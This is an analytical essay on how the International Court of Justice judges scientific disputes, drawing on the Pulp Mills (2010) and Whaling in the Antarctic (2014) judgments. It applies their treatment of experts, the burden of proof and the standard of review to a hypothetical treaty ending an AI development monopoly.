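# International courts judging scientific and technical questions

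## How a scientific dispute comes before an international court

International courts settle legal disputes between states. Their judges are lawyers, but some of the disputes depend on scientific questions, such as whether a factory has polluted a shared river or whether a fleet that kills whales is doing research. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague has decided one case of each kind, *Pulp Mills* in 2010 and *Whaling in the Antarctic* in 2014. Both cases are relevant to the newer question of whether judges could competently declare that the technical conditions for ending a monopoly on artificial intelligence are met.

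Under the proposed monopoly, states would agree by treaty that only one international consortium may develop AI above a set limit (exclusivity). The treaty would name technical conditions that loosen or end this right once they are met (end conditions). A certifying body would first decide whether an end condition has been met, and a state that disagreed could go to court. No such consortium exists, so any statement about how a court would treat one is an inference from cases on other subjects.

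### The Court and its judges

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations and began work in April 1946. Its founding Statute is part of the UN Charter. The UN General Assembly and Security Council, voting separately, elect its fifteen judges to nine-year terms, and no two judges may come from the same state. Under Article 2 of the Statute, candidates must either qualify for the highest judicial office in their own country or have recognised competence in international law, but they do not need scientific training.

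The International Court of Justice's *Handbook* (2019), prepared by the Court's secretariat (the Registry), counts 108 judges elected between 1946 and the end of 2018. Of these, 79 had been law professors, 44 had been barristers and 34 had held judicial office. Many had held more than one of these roles, and the count includes no scientific profession.

States have some influence over who hears their case. A party with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may choose a judge *ad hoc* for that case, but Article 31 of the Statute requires this person to have the same legal qualifications as the other judges, so a computer scientist without a legal career could not serve. The parties may also ask for a chamber, a smaller panel of the Court's judges. When the Court sets up a standing chamber for one category of case, it considers any special knowledge the chamber's members have of the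 field. The Court created one for environmental matters in 1993, but no state ever asked it to hear a case, and the Court stopped electing members to it in 2006.

### Consent, judgments and opinions

Only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ, so companies and international organisations cannot sue there. An ICJ case about the AI consortium would have to be between states, whatever legal form the consortium took.

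The Court also cannot hear a case against a state that has not consented. States give consent in three main ways. First, two governments already in dispute can sign a special agreement that sends the matter to the Court. This had happened seventeen times by the end of 2018, according to the Handbook. Second, a state can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. At that date, 73 states had such declarations in force, most of them with reservations. Third, a treaty can include a dispute clause, which gives a named court or tribunal power over disputes about that treaty. Around 400 treaties in force probably contain a clause naming the ICJ, and the usual wording covers disputes about the treaty's "interpretation or application". An AI treaty would most naturally use a dispute clause, because its members would consent when they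 joined, before anyone knew who would want the monopoly ended.

A contentious case is a dispute between states that ends in a judgment binding only on those states and only for that case. The judgment cannot be appealed, but Article 61 of the Statute lets a party ask for revision if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time, provided its ignorance was not negligent. The party must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. These conditions leave little room for revising a judgment when the science changes. Suppose the Court ruled that an end condition held because a certain safety method worked, and two years later a new kind of AI system defeated the method. Article 61 seems to require a fact that already existed on the day of judgment, so it is at least doubtful that this later development would count.

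An advisory opinion is the Court's non-binding answer to a legal question from an authorised international body, such as the UN General Assembly. There are no opposing parties. States and international organisations may submit written statements, and those that do may comment on the others' statements. The Court follows its procedure for contentious cases as far as it thinks suitable, so it can consider technical evidence. But Article 65 confines the Court to a "legal question". A request that asked only whether some safety technique works would probably fall outside that limit, while one that asked whether a treaty's end condition holds, given an agreed set of test results, would be more likely to qualify.

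### Fact, law and the questions in between

Deciding facts is an ordinary part of the Court's work. Article 36 of the Statute lets states accept in advance the Court's jurisdiction over several kinds of dispute, including those about "the existence of any fact" that would amount to a breach of an international obligation. Scientific cases are awkward because the factual and legal questions tend to come in a single sentence.

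In the *Whaling* case, for example, Australia sued Japan over its whaling programme in the Antarctic, and Japan replied that the programme was lawful because its purpose was scientific. The Court had to decide whether the whaling was "for purposes of scientific research", as the whaling treaty puts it. That depended partly on facts, such as how many whales the ships killed and what data the scientists collected, and partly on the legal meaning of the phrase. A biologist can tell the judges how biologists use the word "research", but has no special authority over what the treaty requires. The parties cared about whether this programme, with these catches and these data, fell within the treaty's words. That question mixes fact and law, so answering it requires both scientific and legal training.

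In the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, attached to the *Pulp Mills* judgment, two of the ICJ's own judges sharply criticized its handling of science. They argued that a court without expert help cannot tell whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model is the right way to study a river's flow, or trace the chain of causes that leads to an algal bloom. But they left it to judges to interpret legal terms, put the facts into legal categories and assess the burden of proof. By that reasoning, judges should still decide the mixed question of whether the whaling counts as research, but only after experts have explained the science.

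An end condition would almost certainly be a mixed question of fact and law too. "The consortium's latest system passed test T" is close to pure fact, but if the condition is "The consortium's systems are adequately controlled", a judge decides what "adequately" means under a treaty with a dispute clause.

### Who must prove what, and how firmly

Three legal rules decide what happens when the science is uncertain, and people outside the law often run them together.

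The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact is not established. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina claimed that a mill in Uruguay was polluting the river between them. Argentina lost on each pollution claim for which the Court found too little evidence, and Uruguay did not have to show that the river was clean. Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected that the Court had applied this rule to issues it could not fully understand without experts, so an observer could not tell whether a party had failed to prove something or the Court had failed to understand the proof. The choice of burden could decide a case about an AI monopoly. If it is doubtful whether the condition for ending exclusivity has been met, the monopoly continues when the state seeking to end it bears the burden, and ends when the consortium's defenders do.

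The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a court accepts a fact. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that waste from a factory killed the fish downstream, a court that requires a fact to be more likely than not will accept this as fact, but one that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt will not. The ICJ's Statute does not set a general standard. It comes nearest in Article 53, which covers cases where one side fails to appear. Before ruling for the other side, the Court must satisfy itself that the claim is "well founded in fact and law", but the article does not specify how sure the judges must be.

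The standard of review is how closely a court examines a decision that someone else was entitled to make first. Suppose a medicines agency refuses to license a drug and the manufacturer sues. The court could study the trials and decide for itself whether the drug is safe, or it could decide only whether the agency reached its refusal in a reasonable way, given those trials. The second task requires much less pharmacology. In *Whaling*, the ICJ took an approach closer to the second, asking whether the design and implementation of Japan's programme were reasonable in relation to its stated aims (objective reasonableness). Under the AI proposal, a certifying body would likewise decide before any court did. Judges would need far less technical skill if the treaty required them to review that body's reasoning rather than decide afresh.

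### Five routes for expertise

Whatever the standard, the judges will need some science explained to them. Specialist knowledge can reach the ICJ by five routes, which differ in who picks the specialist, who can test the advice and whether the parties see it. The articles come from the Statute and from the International Court of Justice's *Rules of Court* (1978), the more detailed procedural code that the judges themselves adopt and amend.

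| Route | Legal basis | Who chooses the expert | Who may question the expert | Do the parties see the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert as counsel | Statute, Arts 42 and 43 | A party | The judges (Rules, Art. 61); the other party can only argue back | Yes, as part of a party's argument |
| Party-appointed expert | Statute, Art. 43; Rules, Arts 57 and 62–65 | A party; under Art. 62 the Court can also arrange for an expert to attend | Both parties and the judges | Yes |
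| Court-appointed expert | Statute, Art. 50; Rules, Art. 67 | The Court, after hearing the parties | Art. 67 gives the parties a right to comment, with no express right to cross-examine | Yes, the Court must send them the report |
| Assessor | Statute, Art. 30; Rules, Arts 9 and 21 | The judges, by secret ballot | The judges, in private | No |
| Undisclosed expert | No article on experts provides for it | The Court | The judges, in private | No, and they may not know that the expert exists |

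These articles are current. The International Court of Justice did not change them in its amendments on intervention by third states, which took effect in June 2024, or in its February 2026 amendment on reports about how states carry out its interim orders (Völkerrechtsblog, *In the Public Eye*, 2026).

The first two routes are easy to confuse because Article 43 lists both experts and counsel among those the Court hears, and a hydrologist can appear as either. If a party calls her as an expert, it must give notice of her name and the points she will cover. She must solemnly declare that she will speak the truth and in accordance with her "sincere belief", and the other side's lawyers may cross-examine her. None of this applies if she sits with the party's legal team and addresses the Court as counsel. The judges can still question her, but counsel may answer later, within a time limit. Devaney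 (2021), in *Reappraising the Role of Experts in Recent Cases*, considers the lack of cross-examination the most serious problem with scientists appearing as counsel, and reports that since *Pulp Mills* parties have generally called their scientists as experts.

The Court can also appoint experts on its own initiative. Article 50 allows it to choose any individual, body, commission or other organisation, at any time in the proceedings. It must first hear the parties, and then issues an order that defines the subject, the number of experts, how they are to be appointed and the procedure. The parties can comment on the resulting report. Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought this the more compelling option for a case like *Pulp Mills*, though they conceded that it gives the parties no chance to cross-examine. They would also have accepted party-appointed experts under cross-examination, but complained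 that the Court had used neither method.

Assessors would be the specialists closest to the decision, because they sit with the judges and join the secret deliberations, though without a vote. They make their declaration at a public sitting, so the parties would know who they were but would never learn what they said in the deliberations. According to the Handbook, the Court had never appointed an assessor as of the end of 2018.

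The parties have even less chance to respond to an undisclosed expert, or *expert fantôme*. Sir Robert Jennings, a former President of the Court, wrote that it had "not infrequently" used cartographers, hydrographers, linguists and others without telling the public or, in general, the parties. Al-Khasawneh and Simma, who quote him, also cite the Court's Registrar, Philippe Couvreur, according to whom these experts work as temporary Registry staff under an oath of confidentiality and the Court never publishes their conclusions. The two judges thought this forgivable where the advice concerned only marginal scientific points, but argued that when the science is central to the case, the parties lose any chance to correct a mistake. A ruling that ended an AI monopoly based on such advice would be unlikely to satisfy the state that lost.

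International organisations can also give the Court information, at its request or on their own initiative, under Article 34 of the Statute and Article 69 of the Rules. The Rules limit this to organisations of states. A certifying body set up by governments as an international organisation could therefore send the Court its test results unasked, but an independent panel of scientists could give evidence only if a party called its members or the Court appointed it.

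## Pulp Mills: disputed science decided by the burden of proof

In *Pulp Mills*, both governments sent scientists to the hearings as counsel, and the ICJ appointed no expert of its own. The judges read the rival reports themselves and rejected all of Argentina's pollution claims as unproven. Three of the fourteen judges voted against that result, and one who voted for it still thought the Court should have sought expert help.

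### The treaty and the two mills

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two states signed a treaty on its use, the Statute of the River Uruguay (the "1975 Statute"). The treaty created a joint body, the Administrative Commission of the River Uruguay (CARU, from its Spanish initials), in which each country has one vote.

The 1975 Statute imposes procedural and substantive duties. Under the procedural duties in Articles 7 to 12, a state planning works likely to affect the river must inform CARU, notify the other state and negotiate. The substantive duties concern the condition of the river itself. The main one, in Article 41, is to protect the aquatic environment and prevent its pollution, which Article 40 defines as the introduction by humans of substances or energy with "harmful effects". The Court read Article 41 as a duty of due diligence, meaning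 that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with proper vigilance.

Uruguay authorised two mills near the town of Fray Bentos to make wood pulp for paper. The Spanish company ENCE received its first environmental authorisation in October 2003 but gave up the site in September 2006. The Finnish company Botnia received its own in February 2005, and its Orion mill began operating on 9 November 2007. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne 2010) reports that the two projects were a $1.7 billion investment, the largest in Uruguay's history, while people on the Argentine bank expected no economic benefit and feared for their farms and tourism. Protesters blockaded the bridges between the countries.

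Argentina sued in May 2006 under Article 60, the dispute clause of the 1975 Statute, and asked the Court to halt construction until it had ruled. The Court refused, and the Orion mill had been running for more than two years when the Court gave judgment on 20 April 2010.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice gave each side part of what it wanted. By thirteen votes to one, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. Uruguay had issued the first authorisations before informing the joint river commission (CARU), sent Argentina the environmental assessments too late, and let construction start while the two governments were still negotiating. By eleven votes to three, the Court found no breach of the substantive duties. Uruguay's judge *ad hoc* cast the only vote against the first finding, and Argentina's judge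 *ad hoc* was one of the three who voted against the second.

In practice the second finding decided the case. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court considered this inappropriate for procedural breaches alone. It also refused compensation, holding that declaring Uruguay in breach of the procedural rules was remedy enough.

### How the judges handled the evidence

Each government filed reports by its own scientists. A third set came through the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. The IFC had helped to finance the Orion mill and hired a consultancy, EcoMetrix, to assess and monitor it. The reports often contradicted one another, and one of the judges asked the parties how much weight each kind deserved. Uruguay wanted the Court to give "special weight" to the IFC's consultants and to be cautious about anything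 paid experts had written for the lawsuit. Argentina agreed that independence mattered, but thought the judges should also consider how careful, complete and accurate each report was. The Court declined to choose between these approaches and wrote in paragraph 168 that it would make "its own determination of the facts".

The scientists' role at the hearings made this harder. Howard Wheater, a professor of hydrology, and Juan Carlos Colombo, who directed an environmental chemistry laboratory, addressed the Court as counsel for Argentina, and the engineer Neil McCubbin did so for Uruguay. In paragraph 167, the Court objected that people who give evidence based on their scientific knowledge should testify as experts or witnesses, so that the other party and the judges can question them. Greenwood, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood*, noted that some of these speakers had helped to write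 the scientific reports on which the Court had to rule, and called their appearance as counsel "unhelpful to the Court and unfair to the other Party". He added that the unfairness was smaller because both sides had done it. The Court's rebuke was about future cases, however, and the scientists were not cross-examined in this one.

Argentina also argued that the 1975 Statute takes a precautionary approach, which broadly means acting against a possible serious harm before the science is certain. It concluded that Uruguay had to prove that the mill would do no significant damage, or at least that the two sides bore the burden of proof equally. The Court rejected both positions, holding that a precautionary approach may help to interpret the Statute, but that the party asserting a fact must still prove it, and that nothing in the Statute provides otherwise. Uruguay did have to co-operate by producing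 any relevant evidence it had. Argentina complained that Uruguay had far better access to information about the mill, but the Court answered that Argentina had collected plenty of data itself and had been able to see Uruguay's.

This reasoning suggests that a general commitment to caution in an AI treaty would not settle who must prove that an end condition has been met. The drafters would need to assign that burden explicitly in the text.

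On the pollution claims, the judges relied mainly on the data "rather than the conflicting interpretations" of the parties and their experts. They compared the measurements with numerical limits from CARU's water-quality standards for the river, Uruguayan regulations and the mill's own permit. The main figures, in milligrams per litre (mg/L), were as follows.

| Measurement | Limit | Figures before the Court | Outcome |
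|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen in the river | At least 5.6 (CARU) | 3.8 according to Argentina; 9.4 on average according to Uruguay's environment agency | Argentina's figure unproven |
| Chlorinated and similar compounds (AOX) in the mill's waste water | At most 6 (Uruguay's environment ministry) | 13 on 9 January 2008 | No proof of more than an isolated episode |
| Phosphorus in the mill's waste water | At most 5 (Uruguayan decree) | 0.59 on average in 2008 | Within the limit |
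| Phosphorus in the river | At most 0.025 for uses such as drinking water and bathing (Uruguayan decree) | Above the limit | No breach, because levels were high before the mill opened and its share was tiny |
| Phenolic substances in the river | At most 0.001 (CARU) | 0.0005 to 0.012 in the latest report | Insufficient evidence that the mill had raised the level |
| Nonylphenols in the river | European Union standards, cited by Argentina | No concentrations printed in the judgment | No proven link to the mill |

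The method worked well in the dispute over dissolved oxygen, which fish and other river life need. A level below the minimum would have broken CARU's standard. Argentina took its low figure from a report by Uruguay's water company, but Uruguay replied that the Spanish word in the report, *oxidabilidad*, meant the water's demand for oxygen and not the amount dissolved in it. Careful lawyers could check Argentina's figure without a chemist, and the judges did so by comparing it with three other sets of measurements, including Argentina's own, all of which contradicted it.

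The Court also used the limits to avoid a harder scientific argument about how to model the river's flow. Argentina had used a three-dimensional model and a year of sonar readings at different depths, while Botnia had used a two-dimensional model. The choice could matter because the river sometimes stagnates or runs backwards near Fray Bentos, which affects how quickly waste disperses. The judges saw "no need" to examine the models in detail. They reasoned that CARU must have considered the river's capacity to absorb waste when it set its standards, and neither party had argued that the standards were inadequate. If the discharges stayed within those standards, the Court could not find a violation.

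This was a sensible use of a technical body's earlier work. But this approach helps only when a limit exists and the parties dispute whether someone has exceeded it. Argentina's most serious claims were about cause and effect.

### Phosphorus and the algal bloom

Both parties agreed that the River Uruguay contained too much phosphorus, which feeds algae, but they disagreed about how much the mill mattered. Uruguay estimated that about 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus entered the river each year from all sources and that the mill contributed about 15 tonnes in 2008, which would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Argentina did not dispute either estimate at the hearings.

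Neither CARU nor Argentina had a standard for phosphorus, so the Court applied Uruguay's. The mill's waste water was well within the limit, but the river exceeded the limit for water quality. The Court did not treat this as a breach of Article 41, because phosphorus levels had been high before the mill opened and Uruguay was taking steps to compensate for the extra load.

The compensation mattered because Uruguay's own environment agency considered it inappropriate to allow any discharge that raised the level of an already critical pollutant, even slightly, unless something offset the increase. In 2005 the agency predicted in its assessment that the mill would discharge 20 tonnes of phosphorus and 200 tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly equal to the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. In April 2008 Botnia and the state water company agreed on treatment of Fray Bentos's municipal waste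 water, which was meant to reduce phosphorus. The judgment gives no figure for how much phosphorus this had removed.

On 4 February 2009, a bloom of blue-green algae appeared on the river. Argentina blamed nutrients from the mill, citing substances from the mill's waste water in the bloom and satellite images of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae. Uruguay answered that the bloom could have started far upstream, and that its most likely cause was extra sewage from the crowds at the yearly carnival in the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú. The two sides agreed that blooms depend on a combination of heat, high nutrient levels, and low or reversed flow. The Court noted this agreement, then rejected the claim in one sentence, finding that Argentina had not established to its satisfaction that the mill's discharges had caused the bloom.

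The result may well be right, given how small the mill's share of the phosphorus was. But an annual total for the whole river is a weak guide to what happens over a few days in one stretch of slow, warm water. Whether the mill's waste could have collected there depends partly on the river's flow, and the judges had declined to examine the models of that flow. They also did not explain which step in Argentina's argument had failed. An expert could have told them whether the substances found in the bloom pointed to the mill or could have come from elsewhere.

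### Nonylphenols and dioxins

Nonylphenols are chemicals that form when certain industrial detergents break down. Argentina claimed that the mill released them, probably because its operators used such detergents to clean the wood pulp and the plant. Its scientists took 46 measurements from water samples. The highest concentrations, some above European Union standards, came from the area in front of the mill and just downstream, and from the algal bloom. Levels were lower further upstream and downstream. Concentrations in sediment near the mill rose rapidly between September 2006 and February 2009. In the same area the scientists found tiny animals called rotifers without their usual spines, clams with reduced fat reserves, and fish with signs of exposure to oestrogen-like substances.

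Uruguay denied that the mill had ever used the detergents in question, either to make pulp or to clean equipment. It supported this with sworn statements from Botnia officials, including one dated 2 October 2009, the last day of the hearings.

The Court rejected Argentina's claim because it found no "clear evidence" linking the chemicals to the mill. It noted that Argentina had tested for nonylphenols since November 2008 but had first raised them in a report filed on 30 June 2009, and that Uruguay had categorically denied using the detergents.

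The absence of an expert is hardest to defend on this claim. Argentina's evidence was circumstantial, but a concentration that peaks beside a factory and falls away in both directions is a reason to investigate the factory. The judges had to weigh that pattern against a denial by the mill's own staff. Under Article 50 of the ICJ's Statute, they could have sent an expert to sample the waste water and check which cleaning products the mill bought. Under Article 62 of the Rules, they could have asked Uruguay for the purchase records. Either step would probably have cost little compared with the rest of the case, and might have settled the point for either side.

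Argentina's claim about dioxins, which are toxic and long-lasting chlorine compounds, was much weaker. Its scientists reported that dioxin levels in sediment were rising but still generally very low, and that they had found a high level in one sábalo, a fish that migrates long distances. Argentina did not allege that anyone had exceeded a limit. Uruguay pointed to the many other factories along the river and to tests in which dioxin levels in the mill's waste water were not measurably higher than those already in the river. The Court again found no clear evidence of a link to the mill, and it is hard to see what else it could have concluded here.

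The Court never said what standard of proof Argentina had to meet. In different passages it asked for "clear", "convincing", "sufficient" or "conclusive" evidence, and these words do not all set the same standard. Judge Greenwood noted that the Court had demanded a high level of certainty when one state accused another of genocide, and he inferred that less serious accusations need less. For pollution, he would have required only that a fact be more likely than not, because a stricter standard would make environmental claims almost impossible to prove. He thought Argentina had failed even this test.

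### The judges who wanted expert help

Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected that the Court had handled both sides' evidence so poorly that no judge could responsibly say whether Uruguay had met its substantive duties. They did not claim that the mill was polluting the river. By their account, the judges heard the arguments, asked "a few token questions", withdrew, and returned with short formal answers. Al-Khasawneh and Simma blamed this on the lack of expert help.

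Either party-appointed experts under Article 62 or court-appointed experts under Article 50 would have met their objection. They noted that the Court could have turned to Article 50 even late in the case, after finding the parties' evidence unsatisfactory. They also pointed out that arbitral tribunals and World Trade Organization panels had used outside experts in comparable disputes.

They also accepted that scientists would influence the law to some extent. A treaty may refer to "significant" damage or a "reasonable threshold", and a judge may need a scientist's findings to decide what such words mean in a particular case. This weakens the division in which experts explain the facts and judges apply the law. This influence was also why they wanted the consultation to be public and to include the parties.

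*Declaration of Judge Yusuf* (Yusuf, 2010) reached a similar view, although Yusuf had voted with the majority. He noted that weighing the data while leaving aside the interpretations was difficult in practice, because the parties had measured the river's flow at different stations, depths and dates, and had sampled its water with different techniques. Deciding whether two such sets of figures can be compared already requires scientific interpretation.

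Yusuf also answered the worry that experts would take over the judges' job. He thought experts should clarify the facts and say whether a method of collecting data is scientifically valid, while the judges decide how much the evidence proves. The Court can also limit the experts' task to the points it finds unclear. He wanted the Court to consider early in each case whether it needed expert help, and warned that factual mistakes would discourage states from bringing scientific disputes to it. Argentina's judge *ad hoc*, Raúl Vinuesa, also favoured court-appointed experts. The International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in pulp mills dispute* quotes him as writing that reliance on incomplete evidence "renders the judgment itself incomplete".

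### What can be said for the majority

A court cannot postpone judgment until the science improves, so it needs a rule for claims that remain doubtful. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Keith* (2010) supports the Court's fact-finding, starting from the point that deciding disputed facts is a central function of courts. Greenwood agreed with Keith about how the Court had assessed the evidence.

There is also a good reason to require the claimant to prove its claim. Otherwise, a state could accuse its neighbour of pollution on thin evidence and leave the neighbour to prove that nothing harmful had happened, which may be impossible. If the Court appointed experts whenever a claimant's evidence fell short, it would risk building that party's case for it. The parties here were well able to build their own cases, with university scientists, government agencies and several years of measurements.

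The judges examined the evidence more thoroughly than the dissenters suggested. Payne called the decision "remarkable" for the detail in which the Court reviewed the evidence, and the passages on dissolved oxygen and phosphorus show that detail. But she also thought expert advice might be advisable in such technical cases, and noted that opponents of a project remain at a disadvantage because they must prove in advance that it will do harm.

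The majority's approach is therefore convincing where the judges could compare a measurement with an agreed limit, or where the claimant had very little evidence. It is less convincing for the algal bloom and the nonylphenols, where the judges had to trace a cause. In its four paragraphs on expert evidence, the Court gave no reason for not appointing an expert.

The Court recognised that its findings were provisional in one respect, because Argentina's failure to prove pollution on the evidence available in 2009 did not prove that the river was safe. It therefore held that Uruguay had to keep monitoring the mill, and that both states had to let CARU assess the mill's effects on the river. Similarly, if a state in an AI case failed to prove that an end condition had been met, the ruling would not show that the condition was unmet, and the state might be able to return later with better evidence.

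### Article 12 and judging a project before it exists

Al-Khasawneh and Simma had a second complaint. In their view, the 1975 Statute gave the Court a more ambitious task than checking for past pollution, and the majority had overlooked it. The argument depends on the procedure for new projects, which has four stages:

1. The state planning the works informs CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether they might cause significant damage to the other state.
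2. If CARU thinks that they might, or cannot agree, the planning state notifies the other state, which has 180 days to respond.
3. If the other state concludes that the works "might significantly impair" navigation, the river's regime or its water quality, it gives its technical reasons and suggests changes. The two states then have another 180 days to reach agreement.
4. If they fail, Article 12 refers them to the chapter on judicial settlement. Its only provision is Article 60, under which either state may bring a dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application" to the ICJ.

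Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought that a case brought under Article 12 differs from an ordinary lawsuit, in which the Court normally decides whether a state has already broken a rule and orders a remedy. Under Article 12, they argued, the two states bring in the Court at the planning stage, when they disagree about what a project might do to the river. The Court would assess the risks and decide what "significant impairment" means for this particular mill and site. The two governments would use that ruling to decide whether to build the mill and in what form. In this role the Court would be the main decision-maker on a scientific question. The two judges thought it would need outside experts even more than in a case about past harm, because it would have to consider long periods, cumulative effects and possible disagreement among scientists.

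The majority read the same words more narrowly. It saw no reason to distinguish between cases brought under Article 12 and Article 60, since Article 12 merely leads to Article 60. That article covers disputes about what the treaty means and whether a state has complied with it. The Court held that nothing in the 1975 Statute gave it "the role of deciding in the last resort" whether to authorise a project. It also rejected Argentina's argument that Uruguay could not build until the Court had ruled, and held that Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk once the negotiating period was over.

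The history of the case also made the forward-looking approach difficult. Uruguay had not followed the early stages of the procedure, and Argentina maintained that this had made Article 12 unusable and that it was suing under Article 60. By the time of the hearings, the mill had been operating for almost two years. The judges had measurements of its discharges, so they treated the case as one about compliance since November 2007 rather than about what the mill might do.

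Greenwood, who supported the majority on the evidence, took a position between the two. He agreed that neither state had a veto, but wrote that if a state sued as soon as negotiations failed, the Court would have to determine whether the proposed works would break the treaty's substantive rules "if carried out". On his reading, the judges could have to predict whether a mill that had not yet been built would violate Article 41. The dissenters would also have them make a prediction, but about the risk of significant impairment more broadly.

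Article 12 is the closest model in the ICJ's cases for an AI treaty with end conditions, because it arguably gave judges a technical question about the future. The judges disagreed about whether it had. Drafters who wanted the Court to decide whether frontier AI could safely be opened to others would therefore have to give it that task expressly, since a clause on "interpretation or application" might lead only to a review of past conduct. They would also have to say what happens while the case is pending. The treaty in *Pulp Mills* did not, and that silence allowed Uruguay to keep building. An AI treaty would begin with an express ban on development outside the consortium, so silence would more likely leave the monopoly in place. However, a state convinced that the end condition had been met could argue that the ban had lapsed and start work at its own risk.

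## Whaling in the Antarctic: was the research programme reasonable?

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme fell outside a treaty exception for scientific research. The judges asked Japan to explain why its researchers needed to kill so many whales, and found the explanation inadequate. Unlike in *Pulp Mills* four years earlier, lawyers cross-examined the scientists. The judges again appointed no expert of their own, and managed without one largely because they did not try to settle the science.

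### Article VIII and the JARPA II programme

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling aims both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry. It created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has a seat. The IWC sets catch limits by amending an annex to the convention called the Schedule. In 1982 it adopted a moratorium that set the limit for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected in time to be exempt, but withdrew its objection in 1986.

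Article VIII of the treaty lets any member government give its nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits and conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling that meets the article's terms is exempt from the moratorium. The government must first show the proposed permit to the IWC's Scientific Committee, whose members are mostly scientists nominated by governments. The Committee can criticise a proposal but cannot block it. The article also lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds from the whales, so Japan could sell the meat.

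Japan started its first research programme, JARPA, in the season after the moratorium took effect for it. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. A second phase, JARPA II, began in November 2005 with yearly targets of 850 minke whales (give or take 10 per cent), 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales. JARPA's yearly target in its last years had been 400 minke whales, with no fin or humpback whales.

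Japan gave four objectives for the new programme: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in the boundaries between whale stocks, and improve the management of minke whales. It said the first two required ear plugs (used to estimate a whale's age), reproductive organs and stomach contents, which researchers could not take from a living animal.

Australia sued in May 2010. New Zealand intervened, which allowed it to address the Court on the treaty's meaning without becoming a party. Australia called JARPA II a "guise" for commercial whaling. The whaling was lawful if Article VIII covered the programme; otherwise, Japan had broken the moratorium and narrower bans on factory ships and on whaling in a sanctuary around Antarctica.

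### The experts and their concessions

In October 2012, well before the hearings, the Court asked both governments which experts they meant to call. The governments exchanged the experts' full written statements in April 2013 and had until the end of May to respond. The lawyers therefore had about ten weeks to study a scientist's written evidence before questioning him.

Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, chief scientist of the Australian Antarctic Program. Japan called Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. Each answered questions from the side that called him, then from opposing counsel, then from several judges.

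Walløe supported the programme overall. He testified that it had already produced valuable information about the Antarctic ecosystem and that Japan's target for minke whales was about right. But he conceded several points, and the judges used most of them against Japan.

| Subject | Walløe's evidence | The Court's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| How Japan set its targets | Japanese scientists had not always explained this in a transparent way | Noted that experts on both sides agreed about the lack of transparency |
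| The minke target | "Of the right magnitude", by his own calculations | Noted that he had not given the Court those calculations |
| Money | Funding seemed to have influenced the targets, which he found unobjectionable | Cited evidence that funding had played a role in the programme's design |
| Fin whales | The proposal was "not very well conceived" | Adopted his reasons as faults in the design |
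| Six-year period for minke calculations | "Arbitrary" | Set this beside Japan's own changing explanations |
| Work with other researchers | Difficult abroad for "personal and political reasons"; could be better within Japan | Said it would have expected more co-operation |

These answers were valuable because they came from Walløe, Japan's own expert. If Mangel had called the fin whale proposal badly conceived, Japan could have replied that scientists disagree, but it could hardly dismiss Walløe's criticism that way.

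Where the experts did disagree, the judges mostly avoided deciding who was right. Mangel and Gales doubted that whales' ear plugs reliably showed their age, and saw little value in examining more stomachs when scientists already knew what the whales ate. Walløe disputed this. The Court called this a matter of scientific opinion and did not choose a side. It concluded that killing whales for research was not unreasonable in itself, then considered the number killed.

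Cross-examination should not get all the credit, because the judges did not record which of Walløe's concessions he made in answer to opposing counsel and which he volunteered. He was also an outsider to the programme, and the Court noted that it had not heard directly from the Japanese scientists who designed it. Cross-examination could test his opinion of the targets, but he could not explain why the designers had chosen them.

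In one of the most damaging questions, a judge asked Japan, rather than an expert, what studies of non-lethal methods it had made before setting its yearly targets. Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997 summarising a disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper about the earlier programme, dated 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The paper described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. The Court found no evidence that Japan had ever studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods.

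### The two-step test

The two governments at first disagreed sharply about how closely the Court should examine Japan's decision. Australia wanted the Court to decide for itself, on objective evidence, whether the programme met the treaty's terms. Japan argued that the judges could intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, however, Japan accepted that the decision had to be "objectively reasonable", supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. *The ICJ Whaling Case* (Gogarty and Lawrence, 2017) traces this standard to the case law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), although the Court never named a source for it.

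The Court set out its own version in paragraph 67, in two steps:

1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Is the killing "for purposes of" that research? To answer this, the Court asks whether the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

A programme must pass both steps. A voyage on which scientists collect genuine data but kill far more whales than the study needs would pass the first step and fail the second. In paragraph 68, the Court added that it would look to the state that issued the permits to explain the "objective basis" for its decision to grant them.

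Australia had asked for a stricter first step. Relying mainly on Mangel, it argued that scientific research under the treaty has four characteristics: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods (including killing whales only when no other method would work), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court rejected this list because it was one expert's account of well-conceived science and did not establish what the treaty's words meant. It also declined to write its own definition. The Court then found in a single paragraph that JARPA II met the first step, because its objectives fitted categories recognised in the IWC's guidelines and scientific staff were collecting and analysing data systematically.

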